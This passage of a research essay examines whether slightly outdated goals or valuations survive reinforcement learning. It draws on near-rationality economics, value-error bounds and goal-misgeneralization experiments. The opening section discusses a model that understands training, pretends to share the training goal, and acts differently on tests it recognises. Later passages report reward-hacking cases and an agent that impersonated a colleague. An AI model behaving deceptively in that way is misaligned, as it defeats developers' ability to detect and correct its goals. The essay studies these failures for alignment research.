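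A model that wants paperclips, by contrast, can keep its idea of the training goal separate from what it wants, and can start pretending even if that idea is poor. So a lot depends on whether the model first develops the right goal or the ability to deceive. Xu expects the ability to deceive to come first, because the pressure to improve a proxy fades as the proxy gets close to the goal, while learning about the world, including how training works, continues to help. In Xu's hypothetical example, the model becomes able to deceive at step 125, long before its goal is right, and the incentive to improve the goal then disappears.

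If Xu is right, small loss and missing signal can apply to the same valuation, one after the other. A second-order loss slows correction, which gives the agent time to understand training, and once it does, the loss is zero.

Wheaton's argument depends on the model's mistakes showing up in training. It is a reasonable answer to the worry about schemers, but it doesn't apply to a robot that only ever sees detours of 2 and 15 minutes. Experiments have not settled whether hidden goals survive. *A post mortem for my goal crystallisation project* describes one attempt that ended without a usable result.

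### Predictions that separate the views

The explanations predict different things about which errors survive and what would remove them.

| | Small loss | Training never separates the values | Agent performs well whatever it values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survive | Small ones | Any size | Any size |
| Higher stakes in the same training | Smaller errors survive | No effect | No effect |
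| More of the same training | Helps | No effect | No reliable correction, though the goal may drift |
| A few revealing situations | Add little, since training already has them | Correct the error | No effect if the agent recognises them as training |

The prediction that only small errors survive depends on an adjustment threshold, which plain gradient descent lacks. Suppose we add one, so that training stops correcting the delivery robot's valuation once the robot loses less than 0.1 minutes per delivery because of it.

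With detours spread evenly from 0 to 20 minutes, the loss of d²/40 falls to 0.1 when d is 2. A robot that starts by valuing the spare at 10 should finish at about 6, and one that starts at 5 should stay there. The largest surviving error should halve to 1 minute if the engineers make each wasted minute count four times as much, or if they train the robot long enough to cut the tolerated loss to a quarter of its current level.

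With only 2-minute and 15-minute detours, robots whose valuations start at 5, 10 and 14 should finish with the same valuations. Quadrupling the penalty would leave their loss at zero, and training ten times as long would repeat situations in which all three already choose correctly. The engineers could then add a 7-minute detour to one delivery in 20. The robots at 10 and 14 would waste 3 minutes on each of those deliveries, or 0.15 minutes per delivery on average. That is above the tolerated loss, so training should push their valuations below 7. They would then choose correctly, so training would not push their valuations further, and the robot at 5 would not change. Getting all three close to 4 would require detours of other lengths.

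The number of revealing deliveries also matters. With one 7-minute detour in 100 deliveries, the average waste is only 0.03 minutes, and the old valuations could persist. The cause would then be small loss rather than missing signal, so more training or higher stakes should help.

A robot that understands training and wants spare batteries for later would decline the 7-minute detours no matter how many the engineers added. To find out what it values, they would have to offer it a detour when it believes training is over.

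## When the loss is small and when it is not

The delivery robot's outdated valuation caused a second-order loss when detours of every length were equally common, but no loss when every detour took either 2 or 15 minutes. So whether a loss is second-order depends on the size of the error, the choices an agent faces, and how good its behaviour was to begin with.

### Kinks

The formula ½kd² assumes a payoff that is smooth around its peak. Akerlof and Yellen say that this fails under perfect competition, where a firm's profit has a kink at the best price. Suppose a farmer has 100 sacks of grain to sell and the market price is $10 a sack. Asking $9.90 costs the farmer $10 and asking $9.80 costs $20, so the loss from asking too little is proportional to the error. If the farmer asks $10.10, no one buys the grain.

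Variation in circumstances can smooth out a kink. Suppose a robot has to meet a van, and each minute either spends waiting for the other is a loss of 1. If the robot's journey always takes the same time, setting off 2 minutes early adds 2 to the loss. If journey times instead vary evenly by up to 10 minutes either side of the average, setting off d minutes early adds d²/20 to the average loss, because it lengthens the wait on some trips and shortens it on others. Setting off 2 minutes early then adds only 0.2. Beyond 10 minutes, each further minute adds 1.

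The farmer and the robot make errors in action. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, worked out how errors in valuation lead to errors in action when the options form a continuum, such as prices or quantities of stock. The resulting error in action depends on how quickly the true payoff falls as the choice moves away from the best option, and how smoothly the valuation error varies from one option to the next.

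An agent chooses how many hours to spend on a task, and being x hours off the best amount reduces its payoff by ½kx². If it overvalues every hour by e, it spends e/k hours too many and loses e²/(2k). With e = 0.1, the loss is 0.005 when k = 1, an ordinary second-order loss, but 0.05 when k = 0.1. A flatter payoff reduces the loss from being a given number of hours off, but the same valuation error then moves the choice further, and this second effect is larger. If the payoff instead has a kink at the best amount, falling by 1 for every hour away from it, overvaluing each hour by 0.1 doesn't change the choice at all.

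The result changes if the agent overvalues one particular option instead of every hour. Suppose k = 2, so that being x hours off loses x², and the agent adds 0.1 to the worth of an option that is 0.3 hours from the best. That option is 0.09 worse than the best one but looks 0.01 better, so the agent takes it and loses nearly the whole valuation error. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn's formula gives a loss proportional to the error in cases like this, and proportional to its square when the error changes smoothly across options. They found smooth errors in models of inventory control and service allocation. One can infer that an outdated worth per key or per minute should do less harm than an outdated preference for one supplier or one route.

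### Rules that were already wrong

If a rule was already off by a, a further error of d adds

½k(a + d)² − ½ka² = kad + ½kd²

to the loss. The first term is proportional to d, which is why small errors are cheap only near the best choice. It also matters which way the new error points. With k = 2 and a = 0.5, an error of −0.1 brings the rule closer to the best choice and gains 0.09.

A stale valuation was right when the agent formed it, so its initial error, a, is zero by definition. But real training may leave a model away from the optimum, because the run stops early or a KL penalty holds the model at a compromise. Such a model can lose a first-order amount when circumstances shift a little.

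The formula also applies when training rewards something slightly different from what the developers want. A policy that earns the most reward is then off by some amount a on the developers' measure. If one of its valuations goes out of date, the loss of reward is second-order but the loss to the developers is first-order. This is an inference, and it parallels Akerlof and Yellen's finding that small errors do first-order damage in an already distorted economy.

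### Errors that add up

Ten equal, uncorrected shifts in the same direction produce ten times the error of one shift and a hundred times the loss. With the curvature of 12 from Akerlof and Yellen's example, a price that is 1% off costs a firm 0.06% of its profit, and one that is 10% off costs about 6%. No single shift accounts for most of the loss, but each adds more than the one before. The second adds three times as much as the first, and the tenth adds nineteen times as much.

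If one shift arrives per period, always in the same direction, and the firm never adjusts, its total loss over ten periods is 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385 times the loss from one shift in one period. If the shifts go in random directions, many cancel, and the average loss in the tenth period is ten times the loss from one shift instead of 100 times.

An adjustment threshold limits this growth because the firm changes its price once the accumulated loss is large enough. An agent that has finished training has no such limit unless someone retrains it or it can update its valuations itself. When something has a trend, a small error at the last check is therefore weak evidence that the error is still small.

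### Choosing between separate options

Many choices have no continuum of options. The robot either makes a detour or skips it. Suppose an agent overvalues option A by d and values option B correctly, and let g be the gap, the amount by which B is really better. If g is negative, A is better and the agent takes it. If g is above d, B still looks better and the agent takes that. It goes wrong only when g lies between 0 and d, and then it loses g. If f(g) is the density of gaps, meaning how common gaps of each size are, the average loss per choice is

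loss = ∫₀ᵈ g f(g) dg ≈ f(0) × d²/2

The approximation holds if gaps between 0 and d are all about equally common. The square comes from multiplying two small numbers: the share of choices that go wrong, which is about f(0) × d, and the average loss from each wrong choice, which is d/2.

With gaps spread evenly from −10 to 10, f(0) is 1/20. An overvaluation of 1 spoils 5% of choices and costs 0.025 per choice on average. An overvaluation of 4 spoils 20% and costs 0.4. Other spreads of gaps give quite different results:

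| How much better B is than A | Loss at d = 1 | Loss at d = 2 | Loss at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10, evenly spread | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The same, but never within 3 of a tie | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| −10 to 10, crowded towards zero | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

If no gap is smaller than the error d, the loss is zero. If every gap is the same, the loss jumps from zero to the full gap once d exceeds it. In the last row, the share of choices in which B is better by t or less is ½√(t/10), so small gaps are common. Quadrupling the error then multiplies the loss by 8 instead of 16.

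Even in the first row, behaviour changes more than reward does, because the share of choices made worse is proportional to d itself. Employment showed the same pattern in Akerlof and Yellen's model.

Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes a voting experiment in which people voted against their own interest more often when they lost less by doing so. But Levine also warns that a small average loss can arise either because someone always earns slightly less than possible or because they occasionally earn much less. An average loss of 0.025 per choice could come from losing 0.025 on every choice or from losing 100 on one choice in 4,000.

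Having more options increases the loss if several valuations are out of date at once, because the agent picks whichever option looks best, which favours the ones it overvalues most. Levine illustrates this with an auction in which about thirty friends bid for a jar holding $3 in pennies. The price typically reaches about $10, since the winner is whoever overestimates the contents most.

### The worst case over many steps

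An agent on a long task makes a series of choices, each affecting the next. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, calculated how much such an agent can lose if its valuation of every state is within ε of the true value and it always takes the action that looks best. They assumed that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ < 1. With γ = 0.9 the agent in effect looks about 10 steps ahead, and with γ = 0.99 about 100.

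At any step, the agent might overvalue the state that one action leads to by ε and undervalue the state that another leads to by ε. It could then pick an action that is up to 2γε worse. The same could happen at the next step, and so on, so the largest possible loss L satisfies L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives

L ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

The bound on the loss is 18ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99, so it rises as the agent looks further ahead. Halving ε, the error in the stored values, only halves the bound. If the agent stores a value for each action instead of each state, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

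A simple example comes arbitrarily close to this second bound. An agent chooses between options A and B at every step, forever, and B is always better by just under 2ε. If the agent overvalues A by ε and undervalues B by ε, it picks A every time and loses almost 2ε per step. The loss is proportional to the error because the gap is always just small enough for the error to reverse the choice.

Singh and Yee add that a small discounted loss need not mean that the agent nearly succeeded. If an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and γ is 0.9, reaching the goal is worth about 0.00003 at the start. An agent that never gets there therefore has a discounted loss of only about 0.00003.

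### Action gaps

In practice, agents often perform almost perfectly while their valuations are still far off, which the worst-case bound can't explain. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explained this using the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the alternative. Valuation errors smaller than half the gap can't change the choice, and if the gap is tiny, a wrong choice loses little.

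Farahmand's condition is that the share of situations with a gap between 0 and t is at most c × t^ζ, for some constants c and ζ. A larger ζ means fewer close calls. The loss is then at most

2^(1+ζ) × c × C × ε^(1+ζ)

where ε is the largest error in the agent's action values. The factor C grows with the horizon, and also with how far the agent's choices can take it into situations that the best policy rarely meets. If ζ is 0, which amounts to assuming nothing about gaps, the loss is proportional to the error, as in Singh and Yee's bound. Evenly spread gaps give ζ = 1 and a loss proportional to the error squared.

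Suppose γ is 0.99 and gaps are evenly spread between 0 and 10 wherever the agent goes, so that c is 0.1. These are the largest losses that the two results allow:

| Largest error in action values | Singh and Yee | Farahmand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.004 |

The length of the task multiplies both columns by 100 but doesn't by itself change the exponent. This follows from an exact identity used by Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, in which an agent's total loss is the discounted sum of what each choice gives up compared with the best action at that point. If the loss from each choice is second-order on average, the total loss is also second-order, though it may be a hundred times larger.

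Farahmand tested the idea on an agent that moves along a line of 500 positions. As its valuations improved, the loss fell roughly as the error to the power 1.85, so cutting the error to a tenth cut the loss to about a seventieth. The theorem covers only two actions, but *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) extended it to any finite number. In that paper's simulation, the loss fell almost in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Valuation errors of this kind usually fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the loss was again close to proportional to the error squared.

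Hu and colleagues argue that this is the normal case when situations vary continuously. When there are only finitely many situations, there is a smallest gap, and errors below half of it cause no loss, though that gap may be very small.

Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, constructed a one-step problem showing that the improvement from gaps can't be greater than bounds of this type imply. So the second-order loss depends entirely on the assumption about close calls, and anyone who relies on it needs some reason to believe that assumption.

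The guaranteed loss also depends on how one measures the valuation error. Farahmand's result that the loss shrinks with the square of the error requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. If we know only the root-mean-square error across situations, the guaranteed exponent with evenly spread gaps drops from 2 to 4/3, and cutting the error to a tenth then cuts the guaranteed loss by a factor of only about 22. If we know only the mean absolute error, the exponent is 1. A valuation that is badly out of date in a few situations and correct everywhere else has a small average error, so averages are least informative about the kind of staleness that might do serious harm.

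### Which case long tasks resemble

The gap in value between two actions includes all their later consequences. When an early choice would ruin a whole project, the gap is therefore huge, and a slightly stale valuation won't change which action the agent picks, provided that its valuations include those consequences. But they may leave them out. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that judge each step on its own merits. The agents made early commitments that looked best at the time, had growing effects and were hard to undo. Two actions can look almost equally good to such an agent even when the real gap between them is large.

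In the simplest model of a long task, every step succeeds with the same probability p and one failure ruins the whole task, so a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. Suppose a stale valuation with an error of d makes each step fail with probability d². Over 100 steps, an error of 0.01 ruins about 1% of tasks, an error of 0.02 about 4%, and an error of 0.1 about 63%. The loss is still second-order while failures are rare, but the error must be much smaller than in a single step for the loss to stay small.

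In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether p stays constant. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected this way, so the problem may matter less for newer agents.

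Errors can persist for other reasons. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

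In another case they describe, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

These runs look more like Singh and Yee's worst case than Farahmand's, because one early error kept spoiling later choices. But Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how many early errors did no harm. Most of the errors were bad decisions or invented facts, and the researchers didn't look specifically for outdated valuations.

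*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found no general theory of how agents' performance declines over long tasks. It reports that outcomes sometimes split into two groups, as in a simulated vending business where some runs made a profit and others failed. An average over such runs could hide the rare large losses that Levine warns about.

In long tasks, the loss from a small error can be small or large. A robot making a thousand separate deliveries is close to Farahmand's case, since a wasted detour on one delivery barely affects the next. An agent writing software over several days may build everything on an early decision, and a small error in that decision can ruin the project. None of these studies measured how often agents choose between options of nearly equal value in their work, which we would need to know to apply Farahmand's result.

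### Checking a particular valuation

One example is the model that still checks every line of arithmetic twice after it has become accurate. To call its loss second-order, we would need to know that two checks were about right when the habit formed, and how far the best number of checks has moved since. If the model is still improving, the error is still growing in the same direction.

We would also need to know how often the second check is a close call, meaning that its expected benefit is only slightly below the time it takes. If such cases are no more common than others, the loss should be roughly proportional to the square of the error. If nearly all the problems are alike, the loss may be zero until the error reaches a certain size and then jump. We would have to count the close calls among the problems the model will be used on, which may differ from those in training.

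We would also need to know whether the model can recover from a wrong choice. An unnecessary check usually wastes a few seconds, but if it makes the model miss a deadline, the whole task is lost. The developers may also be measuring something other than what they care about, in which case a tiny loss of reward could accompany a larger loss to them.

The valuation error is hard to measure because doing so requires the true values. Singh and Yee suggest that an agent instead compute δ, the largest change in its stored values when it recalculates them from one step further ahead. The true error is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the valuations could be off by up to 0.1, and the total loss could be nearly 20.

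## What trained agents do with outdated goals

Most of the evidence about which errors survive training comes from mazes and simple games, because researchers decide what earns reward in them and can often calculate an agent's true values. These values are hard to work out in real tasks.

In the best-known experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Their Keys and Chests task had twice as many chests as keys in the training mazes, and twice as many keys as chests in the test mazes. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests shut.

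In training, this habit only delayed the agent's reward. Each step of delay reduced the reward's value by 0.1%, so opening a chest 10 steps late lowered it by about 1%. Training could therefore have left the habit in place because the loss was small or because there was no signal to correct it.

### Coins and cheese

Two other tasks in the same paper support different conclusions. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always lay, instead of to the coin itself. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, this failure became much less common. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the post that announced the experiments, read the graph as showing a fall to about a third.

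In the Maze task, a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the top right corner, and it learns to go to the corner. The researchers then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

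Maze seems to be a case where errors that lose little reward persist. When the cheese is always placed in a small region near the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner needs only a few extra steps to reach it. If the mouse overshoots by 5 steps and comes back, the 10-step delay reduces the reward by about 1%. The loss grows with the region, and the mouse stops using the corner as a proxy once the region is large.

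CoinRun fits the other views better. When the coin is always at the end, running to the end loses no reward, so training doesn't discourage it. Once the coin moves, an agent that runs past it loses the whole reward for that level. If this happens in 2% of levels, the average loss is at most 2%, which may be no more than the loss from the corner proxy in some Maze runs. Yet training mostly corrected the error in CoinRun, where the loss was total in a few levels, but not in Maze, where it was slight in many. Average loss therefore probably isn't all that matters.

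However, a missing training signal could also explain the Maze result. When the region is small, the cheese is never far from the corner in training. A mouse that goes to the corner and then takes any cheese nearby would do almost perfectly in training but fail when the cheese is at the other end of the maze, and the test mostly measured such cases. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know how much reward the agent lost by following the proxy at each region size.

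CoinRun also shows that an agent's stored valuations can differ from those its choices imply. The network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is used only to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the coin had no clear effect on it. When the researchers made it possible to pass through the end wall, the agent did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just in front of the wall. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

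### How often a proxy has to fail

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which following a proxy goal lowers reward, from 0.001% to 10%. They used their own versions of two tasks, Maze and Keys and Chests, and a third task in which cheese usually sits on a dish and the mouse may learn to go to the dish rather than the cheese. With ordinary training, agents in the first two tasks kept following the proxy until that share reached about 10%. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to correct them.

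In the corner task, agents kept the proxy when it failed in 1% of levels, and lost up to 1% of the reward. That maximum loss is more than ten times the 0.08% of profit that Akerlof and Yellen's inert firm lost in the earlier example. In CoinRun, agents corrected the proxy at 2%, which falls between the results for the dish and the corner, and nobody had tested smaller shares there.

Longer training helped a little. When the dish proxy failed in 0.1% of levels, agents trained beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually abandoned it. When it failed in a smaller share of levels, even 1.5 billion steps made little difference. This fits the small-loss view, in which longer training reduces the size of the loss that can go uncorrected.

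Another of their results fits that view less well. The mouse's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is in the maze. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. When only one grid marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when the proxy rarely failed. Going to the dish lost the mouse exactly as much reward in both versions, so whether an error survives also depends on how easily the network picks up the proxy.

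They also tested practical methods based on their adversary, which selects levels where the agent scores below the best possible score. The strongest method prevented the failure in all three tasks whenever any training levels exposed it, even if only 0.001% did. When the method could also create such levels by editing others, it worked even if the initial training levels included none. A weaker version estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results, and in Keys and Chests it did worse than ordinary training. The agent had rarely scored well in mazes with few chests, so those mazes seemed to offer little room for improvement.

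From the start, training in these experiments included the levels that exposed the proxies, so the proxies were never correct goals that later became outdated. The results therefore show which errors can form and persist, but they are only indirect evidence of which outdated goals would last.

### When a familiar key stops working

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to an outdated valuation. The researchers trained small language models to play text puzzles by showing them 9 million example games. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. In a few puzzles the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. The game displays "nothing" after every failure, so the player can't tell whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed.

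If 5% of locks have changed, each failure makes a changed lock more likely. For a player with one try left, the hammer is the better choice once that chance passes 44%, which happens after two failures. The models learned from example players who switched tools about as often as the lock was likely to have changed. Reinforcement learning then pushed the models towards the better choice, whichever it was:

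| | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lock has changed | 21% | 57% |
| Model picks the hammer before reinforcement learning | 22% | 56% |
| Model picks the hammer afterwards | 10% | 77% |

So training didn't simply strengthen the habit that usually worked, but this result changed when the example games rarely showed anyone switching in time. When the example players switched in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs that compared attempts in small groups learned to switch. When they switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to. Training in those 90 runs also cut the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

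When a player holds both tools and has one try left after two failures, the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key 35%. About 9% of chests get to two failures, so a player who never switches from the key loses about two wins per hundred chests. As in CoinRun, the average loss is small because the situation is uncommon, but the loss in each such situation is large.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate before training. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of success, 35 gave 50%, and 80 gave 90%. The total number of attempts mattered less. In one comparison with the same number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because a second winning attempt in the same group added little.

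With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs of the 1-in-232 models learned to switch, so the signal was present but too rare for the original training budget. We would expect this improvement under the small-loss view. But in the simple model of gradient descent on a quadratic loss, a small error shrinks slowly and never grows, whereas here the old habit became stronger when successes were too rare. This is probably because the key is the better choice on the first and second tries, and the trained models carried that lesson over to the third.

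Most runs also learned to switch tools either in every case or in none. The puzzles tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool, and of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of them, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. The successful runs had learned a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. An outdated valuation that gets no training signal of its own may therefore change because training corrects related ones.

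In these experiments, runs needed about one and a half times as many successful groups when GRPO divided rewards by their spread within a group. A strong KL penalty had a similar effect. The GRPO result counts against the earlier inference that dividing by the spread should strengthen the pressure to correct rare failures.

The largest of these models had 85 million parameters. The figure of 35 groups is specific to these puzzles. The example games included changed locks from the start, so the experiment tests how a model responds when a familiar tool fails, not what happens to a valuation that was right throughout an earlier stage of training.

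### Changing the task midway

In several studies that change the task partway through training, agents usually relearn when their old behaviour fails badly. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that when the sign of the reward was reversed, so that what had been good became bad, all three methods tested finished with nearly full scores. When the agents' observations were reversed, A2C, an older standard method, finished with a score of 0.33, while two versions of a newer method called Disco finished at about 1.

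*Reward Inflation* (2026) describes a simulated robot that trained for a million steps to run forwards and then had to run backwards. The paper's technique, which may help a network stay able to learn, sped up early recovery, but agents with and without it performed similarly later.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) includes something like a menu cost. Its training method penalizes agents for switching between routines that last many steps. The researchers moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, agents with a fixed penalty succeeded 18% of the time, while agents whose penalty fell as the old routine lost value succeeded 52% of the time. Both figures varied widely between runs. Over the next 250 episodes the averages were 88% and 97%, and all ten runs of each kind recovered.

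The fixed charge therefore delayed the correction but didn't prevent it. The threshold rule predicts this when the loss is large, as it was here because the old routines no longer reached the goal. The rule also predicts that a fixed charge would keep a routine in use if it had become only slightly worse, but moving the goal this way doesn't test that.

Old behaviour can last much longer if training keeps using old data. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), learners picked up rules of conduct from humans, then moved to a "sandbox" that rewarded only finishing the task. Before the sandbox, they broke the rules less than 0.1% of the time. Networks that trained only on new experience eventually broke them at least 99.9% of the time. A network that also kept training on all its stored experience, a practice called replay, still broke them no more than 0.01% of the time.

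The researchers also reversed the order, with 2,000 generations in the sandbox followed by 20,000 with humans. At the end, the network with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time. The sandbox made up 9% of its training, so the network may have been reproducing the mixture in its memory. This kind of persistence occurs because the network keeps training on old data, not because the loss is small or the signal is missing.

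Apart from the replay result, these studies support the view that training eventually corrects errors, but only for errors that cause large losses. Someone who expects slightly outdated valuations to survive would have predicted the same recoveries.

### Old values that later training never tests

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when later training is unrelated to an old goal. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a black diamond. Most agents then trained for 3 million steps on a different object, such as a red cross. Afterwards, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

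The 108 agents had fairly consistent preferences. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent. In 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After the second stage, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

This is strong evidence that the old goal persisted because training gave no signal against it. In the second stage, the mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent that still liked diamonds never had one to chase and lost nothing by liking them. Values that training doesn't test might also drift, but these were still detectable after 3 million steps. A much longer second stage might let drift erase them.

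Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences with a simple model that gives each agent a few adjustable values and changes them only as far as each stage's reward requires. Suppose an agent's liking for an object is the sum of its liking for the colour and for the shape. Training on a red cross raises the values of red and of crosses, but doesn't require lowering the value of black or of diamonds. If the first goal had been a red diamond, the agent would already like red, so it would need to learn less about crosses. In the real agents too, a feature that both goals shared became stronger, and the new feature was weaker than it would have been without the overlap.

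An agent's habits can also keep it from finding out that a valuation is outdated. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distorted agents' rewards to imitate psychological disorders, then removed the distortions. One distortion rewarded the agent for returning to a checkpoint, with each visit worth half as much as the one before. Another gave it a shock on a square along the shortest route to its goal, so it learned to take a long detour.

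After the distortions were gone, the compulsive checking faded but the avoidance did not, probably because an agent that keeps checking repeatedly gets no reward for it, while an agent that avoids the square never learns that the shock has stopped. The avoidance faded only when Prasad gradually exposed the agents to the feared situations. Until then, the error persisted even though the detour made every trip longer, because the agent had no experience of the shorter route to compare it with.

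Compulsive checking faded in Prasad's agents, which is encouraging for the earlier example of a language model that checks its arithmetic too often, since that model also performs its habit all the time. But the agents stopped only after the bonus for checking was gone. If training still rewards a means, further training will preserve it. Marklund and colleagues describe an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key. A learned reward function gave the agent reward for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely and never finished the level.

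### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a language model would go after a key it didn't need. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

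Then they removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its moves were optimal 97.2% of the time, but 75% of the others took it towards the key. Some of those would have done so by chance, because a random wrong move in a maze often brings the agent closer to any given object.

In another maze, two paths to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance, and the share of good moves was slightly higher with the key present.

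The model went for the key much more often when doing so required no extra steps. We would expect this if the model gives useless keys a small value that a longer route usually outweighs. But the two mazes also differed in other ways, and two data points are not enough to show how the model's tendency to go for the key depends on the number of extra steps.

The result also doesn't show where the pull comes from. The researchers prompted the model for this task and did not train it on mazes with keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the association is an instrumental valuation that is right in most games but wrong in this one, and nobody knows whether later training put any pressure on it.

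*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) prompted models to pursue an instrumental goal, reducing emissions, until they passed a set threshold, and then to return to maximising profit. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 steps and the second lasted 10. Unlike the older GPT-4o-mini, the newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed. Most of the models tested still drifted from the current goal at times, both before and after the switch, so a model that knows an instrumental goal has served its purpose may still pursue it. This was again a test of prompting, and the models' weights never changed.

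### The experiment that is missing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often a proxy fails, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often a model tries the right action. No one appears to have made a correct valuation slightly wrong and then measured how the loss from keeping it affects how long it lasts. That experiment would test the Akerlof–Yellen argument most directly.

An experiment could use a maze with a main task that gives a reward of 1 and an optional detour to fetch a key. If each key opens a chest worth 0.2 and each step of the detour subtracts 0.01, a key is worth a detour of up to 20 steps. When the detours vary evenly from 0 to 40 steps, the longest one the agent accepts directly measures how much it values a key.

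Once the agent has learned this, the researchers would make half the keys fail at random. A key would then be worth only 10 steps. An agent that still valued a key at 20 steps would waste an average of 1.25 steps per level and lose 0.0125. With only a tenth of the keys failing, the error would be smaller. A key would be worth 18 steps, and the agent would lose just 0.0005 by keeping the old valuation.

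The researchers could change how much reward an error loses, without changing the error itself, by multiplying the chest reward and the step penalty by the same number. If both are ten times smaller, a key is still worth the same number of steps, but any mistake loses a tenth as much reward. The reward for the main task would still be 1, so an algorithm that rescales rewards could not simply undo the change.

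Researchers would then continue training and record how long the agent takes to get halfway from 20 steps to 10. With plain gradient descent and no threshold, making the payoffs ten times smaller should make this take about ten times as long. With an adjustment threshold, the valuation would stop changing once the error reduced the payoff by a small enough amount. Researchers could not distinguish a threshold from slow learning using a single payoff size, so they would need to test several sizes over long runs. They should also compare optimisers, since Adam might correct errors that reduce the payoff slightly almost as fast as errors that reduce it a lot.

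A second comparison would keep the average loss the same and change how often the agent meets a key:

| Levels that offer a key | Cost of each detour step | Average loss per level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 0.000125 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.000125 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.000125 |

If only the average loss matters, the valuation should last equally long in all three cases. The contrast between Maze and CoinRun suggests that the rare, costly errors might disappear sooner, but the puzzle experiments suggest that these errors might last longer, because the agent would have fewer chances to see the better choice succeed. Further runs with no keys during the later training would show whether an untested valuation stays at 20 steps or drifts.

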